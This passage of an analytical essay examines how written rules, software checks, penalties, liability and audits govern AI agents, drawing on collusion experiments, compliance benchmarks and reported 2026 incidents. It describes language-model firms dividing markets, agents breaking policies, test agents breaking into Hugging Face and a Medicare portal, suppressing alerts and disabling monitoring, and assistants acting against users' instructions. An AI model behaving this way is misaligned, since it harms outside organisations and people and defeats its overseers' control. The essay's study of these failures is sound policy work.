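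The argument for the second property begins with agents that run errands for their users across the open internet. These agents may meet often, but nothing binds them together because they have no common procedures and no way to settle disputes. A platform binds them together when it sets terms for their dealings and penalises manipulation.

Moltbook had such rules from early on, so it can't refute the claim that a society needs them, but it does show that they may achieve little. In 85.6% of the discussions that received comments, no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Garcia and colleagues found some patterns familiar from human communities, such as a few members producing much of the activity and attention to a post fading with time. But a ranked feed could produce both patterns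 even if members never responded to one another.

Lee and colleagues doubt that Moltbook is a society because outsiders cannot tell how far its agents decide for themselves or have stable objectives. They define governance to include the consequences of violations, which were often weak or missing on Moltbook, so its rules may be another reason for doubt. If governance requires applying rules as well as publishing them, Moltbook had it only in some cases, such as the action against the four accounts that flooded the site with comments.

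Requiring that rules be "imposed" is also too strict. A society plausibly needs shared rules, but they need not come from the platform's owner. Lee and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose best-known work describes farmers and fishers who made and enforced their own rules for shared water, pasture and fishing grounds. If Feng and colleagues are right about community norms, agents might do something similar.

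Moltbook's checklist gives an agent a reason to visit the site, lists what to do there and limits how often the agent may do it. Without those instructions, many members would have no reason to visit. Ordinary rules, such as speed limits, only restrict people who already have somewhere to go. An agent that follows the checklist is therefore easy to govern, but it is a poor example of a member with its own objectives.

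## Experiments that compare written rules with enforced rules

Activity on Moltbook rose and fell for many reasons at once, so it is hard to tell what effect any new instruction had. In an experiment, researchers can run the same agents in the same environment many times and change only the rules. *Institutional AI* tested a ban on collusion this way. Pairs of language-model agents managed competing firms under three conditions: without the ban, with the ban written in their prompts, and with software that monitored the market and fined offenders.

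### How two firms can divide a market

The firms competed in a Cournot market, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms each make two products, A and B. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while Firm 2 has the opposite costs. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale. These figures come from a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* used as its model. If each firm chooses the most profitable response to the other's output, Firm 1 makes about 47 units of A and 27 of B, and Firm 2 does the reverse. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

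Now suppose Firm 1 stops making B and Firm 2 stops making A. Each produces 60 units of the product it makes more cheaply, sells them at $70 and earns $1,800. Either firm could earn another $200 by making and selling 20 units of the product it dropped, but this would cost the rival $600, and the rival could retaliate in the next round. Both firms therefore have a reason to stay out of each other's market, even if they never communicate. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents divided the market like this although nobody had told them to collude.

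*Institutional AI* measured such a division in two ways. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.54 in the equilibrium above and 1 when a single firm makes the whole product. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average, which rises from 0.27 to 1. The researchers then calculated how far each measure exceeded its equilibrium value:

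excess = (observed value − equilibrium value) ÷ equilibrium value.

In the example, concentration exceeds its equilibrium level by 86% and specialisation by 267%. The researchers converted these excesses into a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A run scored 4 if concentration was more than 80% above equilibrium or specialisation more than 150% above it, so the example would count as severe. Some combinations of smaller excesses also scored 4.

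### No rule, a written rule and an enforced rule

In every condition, the prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The second condition added a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. It warned that decisions "may be monitored", but there was no penalty for ignoring the notice.

In the third condition, software compared the market results with fixed thresholds every round. It first warned a firm that crossed them. If the problem continued, the software fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could eventually suspend it for several rounds. Every round, each agent also received a notice that gave both firms' status and explained how to regain good standing. The agents could choose their quantities freely except during a suspension, so this condition tested sanctions rather than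 prevention.

The fines are meant to deter collusion. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which makes collusion unprofitable if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. If the fine equals the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. The researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per condition, or 90 runs per condition:

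| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written rule made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. With the rule, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. If penalties had no effect, all six averages would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

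Even with penalties, many agents did not comply from the start. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round.

### How much of the difference came from enforcement?

The agents under penalties also had more information. They received notices when the software found a problem, with advice to diversify, while agents in the second condition read the same general prohibition every round. A fourth condition with these notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the threat of losing money. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in preliminary runs but used a single fixed text for the written rule. A clearer rule might have worked better, since this one also included an instruction to maximise the firm's own profit, and an agent could reasonably think that making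 only its cheapest product was the way to do so.

Another difficulty is that the software penalised high concentration and specialisation, the same two measures used to calculate the collusion score. A firm could therefore improve its score by making a little more of its second product, whether or not customers benefited.

The score can also be high when customers are not paying more. Agents in the 2024 experiment often made about 80 units of one product and five of the other. If the two firms in the example did this, each favoring a different product, the score would be 4. Yet each product would sell for $57.50, less than in the competitive equilibrium, and each firm would earn about $1,438, slightly less than it would by competing. Average total profit in *Institutional AI* fell from $79,829 without rules to $66,815 with penalties, but the drop could partly reflect the fines.

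The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalties changed what the firms produced, but weaker evidence that the penalties protected customers. It was also a hard test of the written rule, because the agents' assigned goal gave them a reason to break it.

### Finishing a task without breaking the rules

A customer-service agent usually has less reason to break its employer's rules. An airline may tell its agent to help passengers but never to refund a flight that has already departed. The agent gains nothing from an improper refund, so it is more likely to break the rule by mistake or because a customer persuades it.

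Tests of web agents used to count only finished tasks. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure, completion under policy. An agent scores 1 on a task if it finishes without breaking any applicable rule, and 0 otherwise. The three agents tested finished 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they finished. On tasks with five or more rules, they finished only 7.1% without breaking one. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because newer agents finish far more tasks.

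*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 simulated tasks in fields such as retail, travel and customer support. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells software for such tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must pass every check listed for a task. The checks can cover what the agent tells the customer, which steps it takes and what the company's records contain at the end. In one case, an agent's reply and sequence of steps were correct, but it had processed a $15.50 purchase twice, so the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

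Some tasks also forbid certain acts, such as using a prohibited tool, changing a protected record or using another customer's details. On these tasks, the systems avoided every forbidden act in 91.2% of trials but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. They followed the rules but failed to do the permitted work properly in 24.4% of trials, and broke the rules in 8.8%.

If nobody checked for forbidden acts, the completion rate would be at most 75.6%, compared with 66.8% when only compliant trials count. The higher figure assumes that every trial with a breach was otherwise perfect. At most 12% of completed tasks therefore involved a breach, compared with 38% in the 2024 test. The two tests' tasks and rules differ too much to measure progress precisely, but agents that are told a rule now seem to follow it most of the time when they have little reason to break it.

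An agent may pass a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system overall, passed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds, but only 78.2% in all three. A company that tests an agent only once before using it could therefore overestimate how reliable it is.

Other widely used tests still give compliance little or no direct weight. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes an airline task from τ²-bench, an established test of customer-service agents. The task's score depends on whether the agent leaves the reservations database in the correct state and tells the customer the necessary facts. A language model also judges compliance with the airline's policy, but its judgement does not affect the score. An agent that issued an improper refund would still fail because the refund changes the database. But if the policy required the agent to ask before changing a booking,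 an agent that made the right change without asking could pass.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found that such tests did not establish whether an agent had followed every applicable policy, so it uses its own violation labels. By those labels, the model GLM-5.2 violated a policy in eight of 60 runs of simulated office work.

### What software checks add

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in a prompt with the same rules backed by software. It tests agents for airline bookings, in-car voice assistance and medical records. The prompt contained all the rules in both conditions, but in the second, software also checked each action before it took effect. For example, if an agent tried to cancel another passenger's ticket, the software rejected the request and explained why.

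| Agent and model | Runs with a breach, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks reduced breaches to zero by design, because Hong and colleagues counted only breaches that the software could block. The more informative result is that the agents did not complete fewer tasks. The gains in task completion were statistically clear for the car assistant and the medical agent, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent whose action is rejected reads the error message and tries a permitted alternative, whereas an unchecked agent carries out the wrong action and stops.

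GPT-5 broke far fewer airline rules than the older GPT-4o, so better models reduce the need for checks. But when simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a rule, GPT-5 broke one in 62% of runs without checks. The table therefore understates the case for checks at companies that expect dishonest users.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the software company Redpanda in which external controls nearly eliminated breaches. With the controls, agents completed more tasks in compliance with the rules, but fewer tasks overall.

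Software could enforce 42 of the airline's 51 rules, mostly by checking a request against the database. One rule it could not enforce forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A passenger who says "this delay ruined my holiday" may or may not be asking for money. The airline could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then refuse people who ask in other words.

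An experiment can compare written and enforced versions of a rule only if the rule is stated explicitly. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agents' safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no explicit safety or security rules. Agents in those tests were supposed to know without being told, for example, that they should refuse to forge a passport. Failing such a test may show that a model lacks the expected judgement, but it does not show that the model disobeys written rules.

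### Agents that make their own rules

In these experiments, people wrote the rules the agents had to follow. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that agents owned by different people should make many of the rules themselves. Its design divides power among three branches. Agents propose, discuss and vote on rules, software executes the rules, and humans judge disputes and answer for the agents they own.

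The agents' laws are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers). For example, a group of agents that agrees to translate a book could vote for a contract that sets the budget, deadline and required quality. A "Codifier" agent turns the decision into a program, and other agents compete to do the work. If one behaves suspiciously, software can freeze its task before a human intervenes. The agent's owner ultimately bears any penalty. Humans set the basic limits in foundational contracts, which agents cannot change.

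A smart contract is both the written rule and the software that enforces it, so a developer need not build enforcement separately. But the Codifier must correctly convert the agents' decision into a contract, which is difficult for a requirement such as "translate the jokes well". Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the public ledger also does not show what happens inside the software that does the work. Holding the owner liable is useful only if the owner is a real person whom a court or another authority can find.

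Ruan and Zhang describe a pre-registered experiment, meaning that researchers record its methods in advance. It is designed to test, among other things, whether agents cooperate in economies of 50 to 1,000 agents that share limited resources, and whether governance still works as their number grows. The design alone is not evidence that the arrangement works. Ruan's earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), illustrates the same division of powers with a case study of an international financial settlement, but does not test a working system. That paper also promotes a blockchain and token from NetX, the organisation both researchers work for, so an independent test would be especially useful.

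Research on people gives some support to the idea. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by Elinor Ostrom in which groups shared a resource. The groups achieved 37% of the possible benefit without communication and 97–100% with repeated discussion and penalties they had chosen themselves. Ostrom also found that people complied better with rules they had made than with identical rules imposed from outside. In a later version with five language-model agents, agreements backed by sanctions produced full efficiency, but communication alone failed. This matches the result of *Institutional AI*, though a test with five agents is limited evidence for a design intended for 1,000.

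### The terms of coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents also rely heavily on written rules. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 documents that govern nine coding tools, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor. Two researchers independently read the documents and compared the terms on ownership, responsibility, data and automated use.

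The documents generally let users own the code an agent produces but make them responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to cover certain losses or legal claims against the company. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater.

This division is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggested line before accepting it, but less so when she asks an agent to update an online shop overnight and it changes 300 files. If one change exposes customers' addresses, the terms still treat the agent's work as her own use of the tool, even though she may have had no realistic chance to review it all. The provider, which designed the agent, may owe her very little.

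Treude studied software companies' terms and concludes that they restrict use by contract but leave enforcement to users and organisations, with no technical mechanisms to put the restrictions into effect. This is too broad as a description of how the companies operate, because Treude did not study their products. OpenAI's terms, for example, deny some business customers legal protection if they have switched off its safety features, so such features evidently exist. But it is still true that a contract cannot make a programmer review the agent's code, even if it requires her to.

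The owner of a coding project can use both written and enforced rules. Many projects now contain a file called AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents instructions in plain language. The owner of a shop could use this file to tell agents not to change the payment code, and could also configure the project's server to reject any such change until a person approves it. The file may help a cooperative agent avoid wasted work, and the server can stop an agent that misses or misunderstands the instruction.

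### From simulations to real platforms

The agents in the Cournot experiment could not leave the market and return as new firms, which suspended sellers on a real marketplace may be able to do. The experiment's software also had access to every quantity each firm produced, whereas a platform may not know which of its visitors are agents. Both differences suggest that similar penalties would be less effective outside the laboratory. The researchers warn that agents could learn to stay just within fixed thresholds, and they did not test larger markets or firms that can talk to each other.

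How widely these results apply also depends on who controls the agent. In the customer-service tests, one company supplies both the agent's instructions and its tools, so an airline could apply the results fairly directly to its own chatbot. But Amazon cannot write its Conditions of Use into the prompt of Muse, Meta's shopping agent. Evidence about prompts is therefore most useful to agent providers and companies that run their own agents. Moltbook is an unusual case because outside agents regularly fetch its instructions. Software checks are useful to more companies, since a shop's server can reject a late return no matter who built the agent requesting it.

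The breach rates in these experiments are a poor guide to what a platform should expect. Researchers choose test tasks partly because they are difficult, and a model playing a customer may be more patient or predictable than a real one. *Institutional AI* cites research suggesting that models can behave differently if they infer that someone is testing them. The 8.8% breach rate in *CRM-Agent-Bench* therefore does not mean that a shop with 100,000 agent visits a day should expect 8,800 breaches.

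The effect of a software check carries over more easily from experiments to real use, because it does not depend on the agent's motives or on whether the agent recognises a test. But a check is only as accurate as the records it uses. In a simulation, the researchers write the database, so it correctly shows whether a passenger has flown. A real airline might have recorded a passenger as on board when she missed the flight. The check would then block a refund she was entitled to, and the agent could only refer her to someone who can correct the record.

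## Where the model fails for more capable agents

A company has the most control over an agent when it supplies the agent, writes the rules and runs the software that enforces them. AI companies do all three in the closed environments where they train and test new models, yet two of them lost control of agents there in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during tests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

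### Outsiders and late notice

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so whatever rules governed the test gave it no rights. An Australian government agency was in the same position and also had to wait for OpenAI to tell it what had happened. On June 19, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23.

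OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after learning of it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 without mentioning the incident. Altman may not have known about it at the time.

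Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said staff had treated the intrusion as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts to discuss it with. He said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is a clear improvement, but it is OpenAI's own policy and the company can change it.

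### The official responses

Australia has gone furthest towards new rules. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies there still decide whether to disclose such incidents. In November the government accepted every recommendation of a review it had ordered. A law planned for 2027 would require AI companies to report incidents immediately. It would also create a regulator that could evaluate models itself and impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

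The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, but may have trouble applying it. Its AI Office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and the agents were still in training or testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading makes sense, because research is usually exempted on the assumption that experiments stay in the laboratory. In early December the European Commission was planning to open formal proceedings that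 month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state says OpenAI told it of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Many of these incidents may have harmed nobody. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

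Fifteen other state attorneys general had told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, according to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Any federal legislation will be left to the next Congress, where the Associated Press expects it to be hard to pass (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

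### Rules cannot foresee every act

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each party must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything and writing a clause for each possibility would cost more than it was worth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies this idea to AI. Specifying a reward for a robot is much like writing an employment contract.

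"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot may knock it over, because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the missing term and she expects trouble if she ignores it.

A conduct code has gaps of this kind too. Linden Lab did not ban land bots in Second Life until residents had been losing parcels to them for years. A scripted bot does only what its author thought of, so a developer can eventually list the common abuses. But an agent that works out its own way to complete a task can find one that neither its user nor the developer had considered. A human assistant who could not find figures on medical spending would write to the ministry or report that they were unavailable,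 without needing a rule against entering the non-public part of a government server.

A code can tell an agent to behave as a careful employee would, without listing specific acts. A language model, unlike the robot, has read a great deal about careful employees, and customer-service agents already follow most of the rules they receive when they have little reason to break them. Such an instruction is a good solution where the agent lacks only knowledge of what people expect. But knowing a custom does not by itself give an agent a reason to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's worker walks around the vase partly because she would be held responsible for breaking it.

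An agent can disobey an instruction even when it is clearly worded. NewCore, a company that sells security for agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 attempts in five days to open apps on its employees' accounts. The attempts failed. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, one employee had told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried to open every app it had ever been connected to. NewCore has an obvious interest in such findings.

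### Boundaries and repeated attempts

Prevention by software is only as good as the design of the barrier. A flaw that a bot would never find may not stay hidden from agents that try something else whenever an attempt fails. Let *q* be the chance that a single attempt gets past a barrier. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

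Suppose *q* is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 0.1%, so a developer who tests the barrier ten times will probably conclude that it is sound. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. If that many agents each made 15 attempts at this hypothetical barrier, the chance that at least one attempt would succeed is 65%. That figure would be lower if copies of one model all tried the same things, and higher if the agents learned from one another's failures.

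The usual remedy is a second barrier. If it also fails once in 10,000 attempts, independently of the first, the chance that any of the same 10,500 attempts gets past both is only about 0.01%. Monitoring can act as a second barrier if someone responds in time, and Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI now monitors its tests as they run, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. But this calculation doesn't hold if an agent can weaken both barriers at once. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

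Most platforms have an easier task than OpenAI, which had to close every route out of the environment to contain its agent. An airline that wants to prevent refunds after departure needs a reliable check only at the point where its server issues refunds, regardless of how the agent got there. The 2026 incidents are therefore weaker evidence against narrow checks than against containment.

### What a ban costs an agent

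A sanction deters only if the expected penalty, *p* × *s*, is at least as large as the gain, *g*. Suppose a forbidden trick in an online game earns $30 worth of currency, and the developer catches one use in ten. A player has spent three years on her account and values it at $600. An agent uses an account that its operator can replace for $2:

| | Player with a valued account | Agent with a cheap replacement |
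|---|---:|---:|
| Gain from one breach | $30 | $30 |
| Loss from a ban | $600 | $2 |
| Expected loss at 10% detection | $60 | $0.20 |
| Detection rate at which the breach stops paying | 5% | None |

The player has good reason to obey even though she would probably not be caught breaking the rules. The agent's operator, however, would profit even if the developer caught every breach, because losing an account costs only $2. At 10% detection, an account lasts for ten breaches on average, so each $2 account brings in about $300. Better detection, on which Blizzard spent much effort with Warden, cannot solve this problem alone.

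The developer can reduce the gain instead. Suppose it holds the $30 for a month, detects 95% of breaches in that time and cancels the payment for each one it detects. The operator keeps the money in one case in 20, for an expected gain of $1.50, and loses the account in the other 19, for an expected loss of $1.90, so the trick is no longer profitable. This works for currency and goods that the platform can take back, but not for data, because the developer cannot cancel the copy once an agent has copied a customer list.

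Penalties can affect an agent that owns nothing, as the fines in the Cournot experiment showed, but the firms in that experiment could not easily be replaced. Deterrence is harder when nobody chose the breach. According to OpenAI, no one at the company wanted an agent to enter the Medicare portal, so nobody had weighed a gain against a penalty. The threat of a penalty could still have made OpenAI more careful when it set up the training run.

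### Copies and agents without a name

An operator who can run one agent can usually run a hundred, limited only by the cost of computing. Suspending one leaves 99 running, and a shared limit like Second Life's helps only if the platform knows who owns them. If an agent doesn't identify itself, its victim may not know whom to complain to. Services Australia apparently learned of the intrusion in June only because OpenAI told it.

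In *The Rise of AI Avatars*, Cheong (2024) raised the concern that as AI-driven avatars in virtual worlds become more autonomous, it may become harder to attribute their actions to a person or company. The people they harm may have nobody to claim against.

But copying also helps enforcement, because a provider that corrects its model can correct every copy it runs, while human cheats have to be warned one by one. Providers also keep records. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own logs, and after the Hugging Face incident Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for intrusions into Australian government sites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that it had found none. With signed requests, a website could also tell which provider an agent came from. These advantages all depend on a provider that runs the agent and cooperates. Someone who downloads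 an open model can run copies on their own machines without keeping logs or signing requests. Australia plans to make evaluation of open models compulsory, which could reveal what a model can do but not who is running it.

### People who never joined the platform

Fairfield objects that a contract protects only the people who sign it. This objection is stronger for capable agents, because they use many services in one task. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Reuters reviewed more than 24 internal posts in which Meta employees described unprompted actions by Muse, the company's shopping agent and general assistant. One employee discovered that Muse had read private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, when the agent reminded them to answer one. Meta called these isolated incidents.

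Suppose the message came from a friend who has never used Muse. He accepted Signal's terms but not Meta's, and he has no Muse settings to change or account to close. Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its app. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called the fix incomplete because an agent might still find the messages in files on the device.

Strangers normally rely on the law rather than contracts. A factory's neighbours, for example, can complain about poisoned water without having an agreement with its owner. But the main American anti-hacking law penalises *intentional* access. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool, not a person, and attributed its visits to Amazon to the shopper who had asked for them. If nobody asked an agent to enter a government portal, there may be nobody with the intent the statute requires. California's claims seem to avoid this problem.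 The state can argue that OpenAI made misleading promises about safety and that the danger of its tests outweighed their value, and neither argument requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant an agent to break in.

National reporting rules can also miss foreign developers. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the parliamentary committee wants developers that deploy frontier models and autonomous agents in Australia to report incidents. OpenAI has customers there, so the requirement could apply to it. A foreign laboratory with no Australian business could run the same test and harm the same portal without having to report it.

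### Making someone pay

The simplest way to supplement a conduct code is to make a person liable for every agent. In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, compared an agent's behaviour to a dog bite, for which the owner is responsible and cannot plead that "the dog went rogue". He would hold whoever releases the agent liable. The comparison is persuasive for OpenAI's tests, where one company built, ran and supervised the agent. It is less clear for Muse, because the user sends the agent out but Meta trains it and can change it overnight. A rule that always blamed the user would often punish someone who could not have prevented the harm. It would be fairer to hold the provider liable for faults in the agent and the user liable for what they asked it to do, though courts would have to separate the two.

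Cheong discusses two ways to fill the gap in attribution. A court could look behind the avatar to the person who controls it, as courts sometimes disregard a company's separate existence to reach its owners. Alternatively, the law could make the avatar itself a legal person that can own property and pay damages. Legal personhood is of little use to a victim unless the avatar has property. If the operator sets aside money in advance to cover harm the agent causes, the victim can collect from that money without the agent being a legal person.

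A deposit would also change the deterrence calculation. With 10% detection and a $2 account, the operator in the example would have to risk $298 more for the expected loss to equal the $30 gain:

0.1 × ($298 + $2) = $30.

Honest operators would bear some of the cost. If the developer wrongly confiscated 1% of deposits a year, they would lose about $3 per agent a year on average. An operator with 1,000 agents would also have to set aside $298,000, which Meta could easily afford but a student could not. Someone other than the platform should decide when an operator forfeits a deposit, since a developer that keeps the money gains from finding breaches. The judge in Marc Bragg's case objected to similar terms, under which Linden Lab could take a resident's money on suspicion. Deposits suit small, predictable harms such as spam, but no practical deposit would cover an intrusion into a hospital.

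For such harms, liability must reach the provider's own assets and be large enough to influence it. California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, too little to influence a large AI company. The court might instead count every misleading statement, or every person who relied on one, which would raise the total considerably. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. Those remedies would probably affect the company more.

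### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to the law into the agent. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, agents should serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. Earlier proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, but language models can read the law directly. The paper would place legal duties on the agents themselves, which would not require giving them rights.

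Training agents to refuse to break the law would help with several of the problems above. The law contains broad standards as well as specific rules, so it covers acts that no conduct code mentions, and it protects people who have signed no agreement. An agent trained this way would also comply without the threat of losing an account.

But the law is not always clear enough to follow. After the injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, a cautious shopping agent would have stayed out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in August. An agent that refused to act whenever the law was unclear would defer to every aggressive legal claim by a large company, while one that refused only clear violations would leave many disputes unresolved.

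An agent can also obey the law without obeying a platform. A shopper who uses an agent on Amazon may break the Conditions of Use, but she is probably not committing a crime, so an agent trained to respect core criminal law might go ahead. If providers instead trained agents to treat every breach of terms as illegal, a platform could create binding law for everyone's agents by editing a web page. Judge Callahan rejected a similar extension of copyright in the Glider case. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid that result by focusing on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but platforms would still need their own enforcement.

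Finally, someone has to verify that the training worked. The provider cannot do this by questioning the model, because a model that has learned to describe the law accurately may still break it during a long task.

### Outside audits

The Australian committee recommended that independent experts have access to AI companies' systems and report to the government the risks and incidents they find. OpenAI supported annual independent audits in a letter to California's governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, leading AI companies also signed an accord with President Trump that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

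An auditor would learn little by reading records at random. If there were 80 serious incidents among two billion runs, a random sample of a million runs would contain 0.04 incidents on average, so the auditor would almost certainly find none. Auditors would learn more by testing the controls, for example by staging a harmless breach to see whether the alarm sounds, who responds and how soon. They could also compare the company's list of known incidents with what it has told the people affected. In August 2026, that comparison would have shown that OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion and had not told Australia.

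Audits have limits even when companies cooperate. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons harder to understand. The institute wants compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models. An annual audit may also come too late, since the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions were only about a month apart. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one. The committee's proposal that auditors report to the government as well as to their clients would reduce that problem.

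### Rules shared between organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much common governance they have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. At each step, the organisation that deploys an agent loses more of the useful controls.

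OpenAI's test was meant to be a case of singular governance, but it became a problem of the open internet when agents reached other people's systems. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to identify which kind of system it operates before choosing its controls. With capable agents, it would also be prudent to plan for that classification being wrong.

As part of such a plan, AI companies and the operators of important services could agree on an address that someone monitors around the clock, a deadline for the first notice and a list of records the AI company must preserve. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12, so if it had agreed on a 48-hour deadline with Services Australia, the agency would have heard by August 14 at the latest instead of September 10.

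Companies can reach such agreements faster than parliaments can pass laws, and Kwon's new notification policy could easily be part of one. But the companies with the best safeguards have the most reason to join, and an agreement does not bind those that stay out. A small website also cannot negotiate with every laboratory whose agent might visit it. Compulsory reporting would cover both cases, at least in countries that adopt it, by giving victims the right to a warning without a prior agreement.
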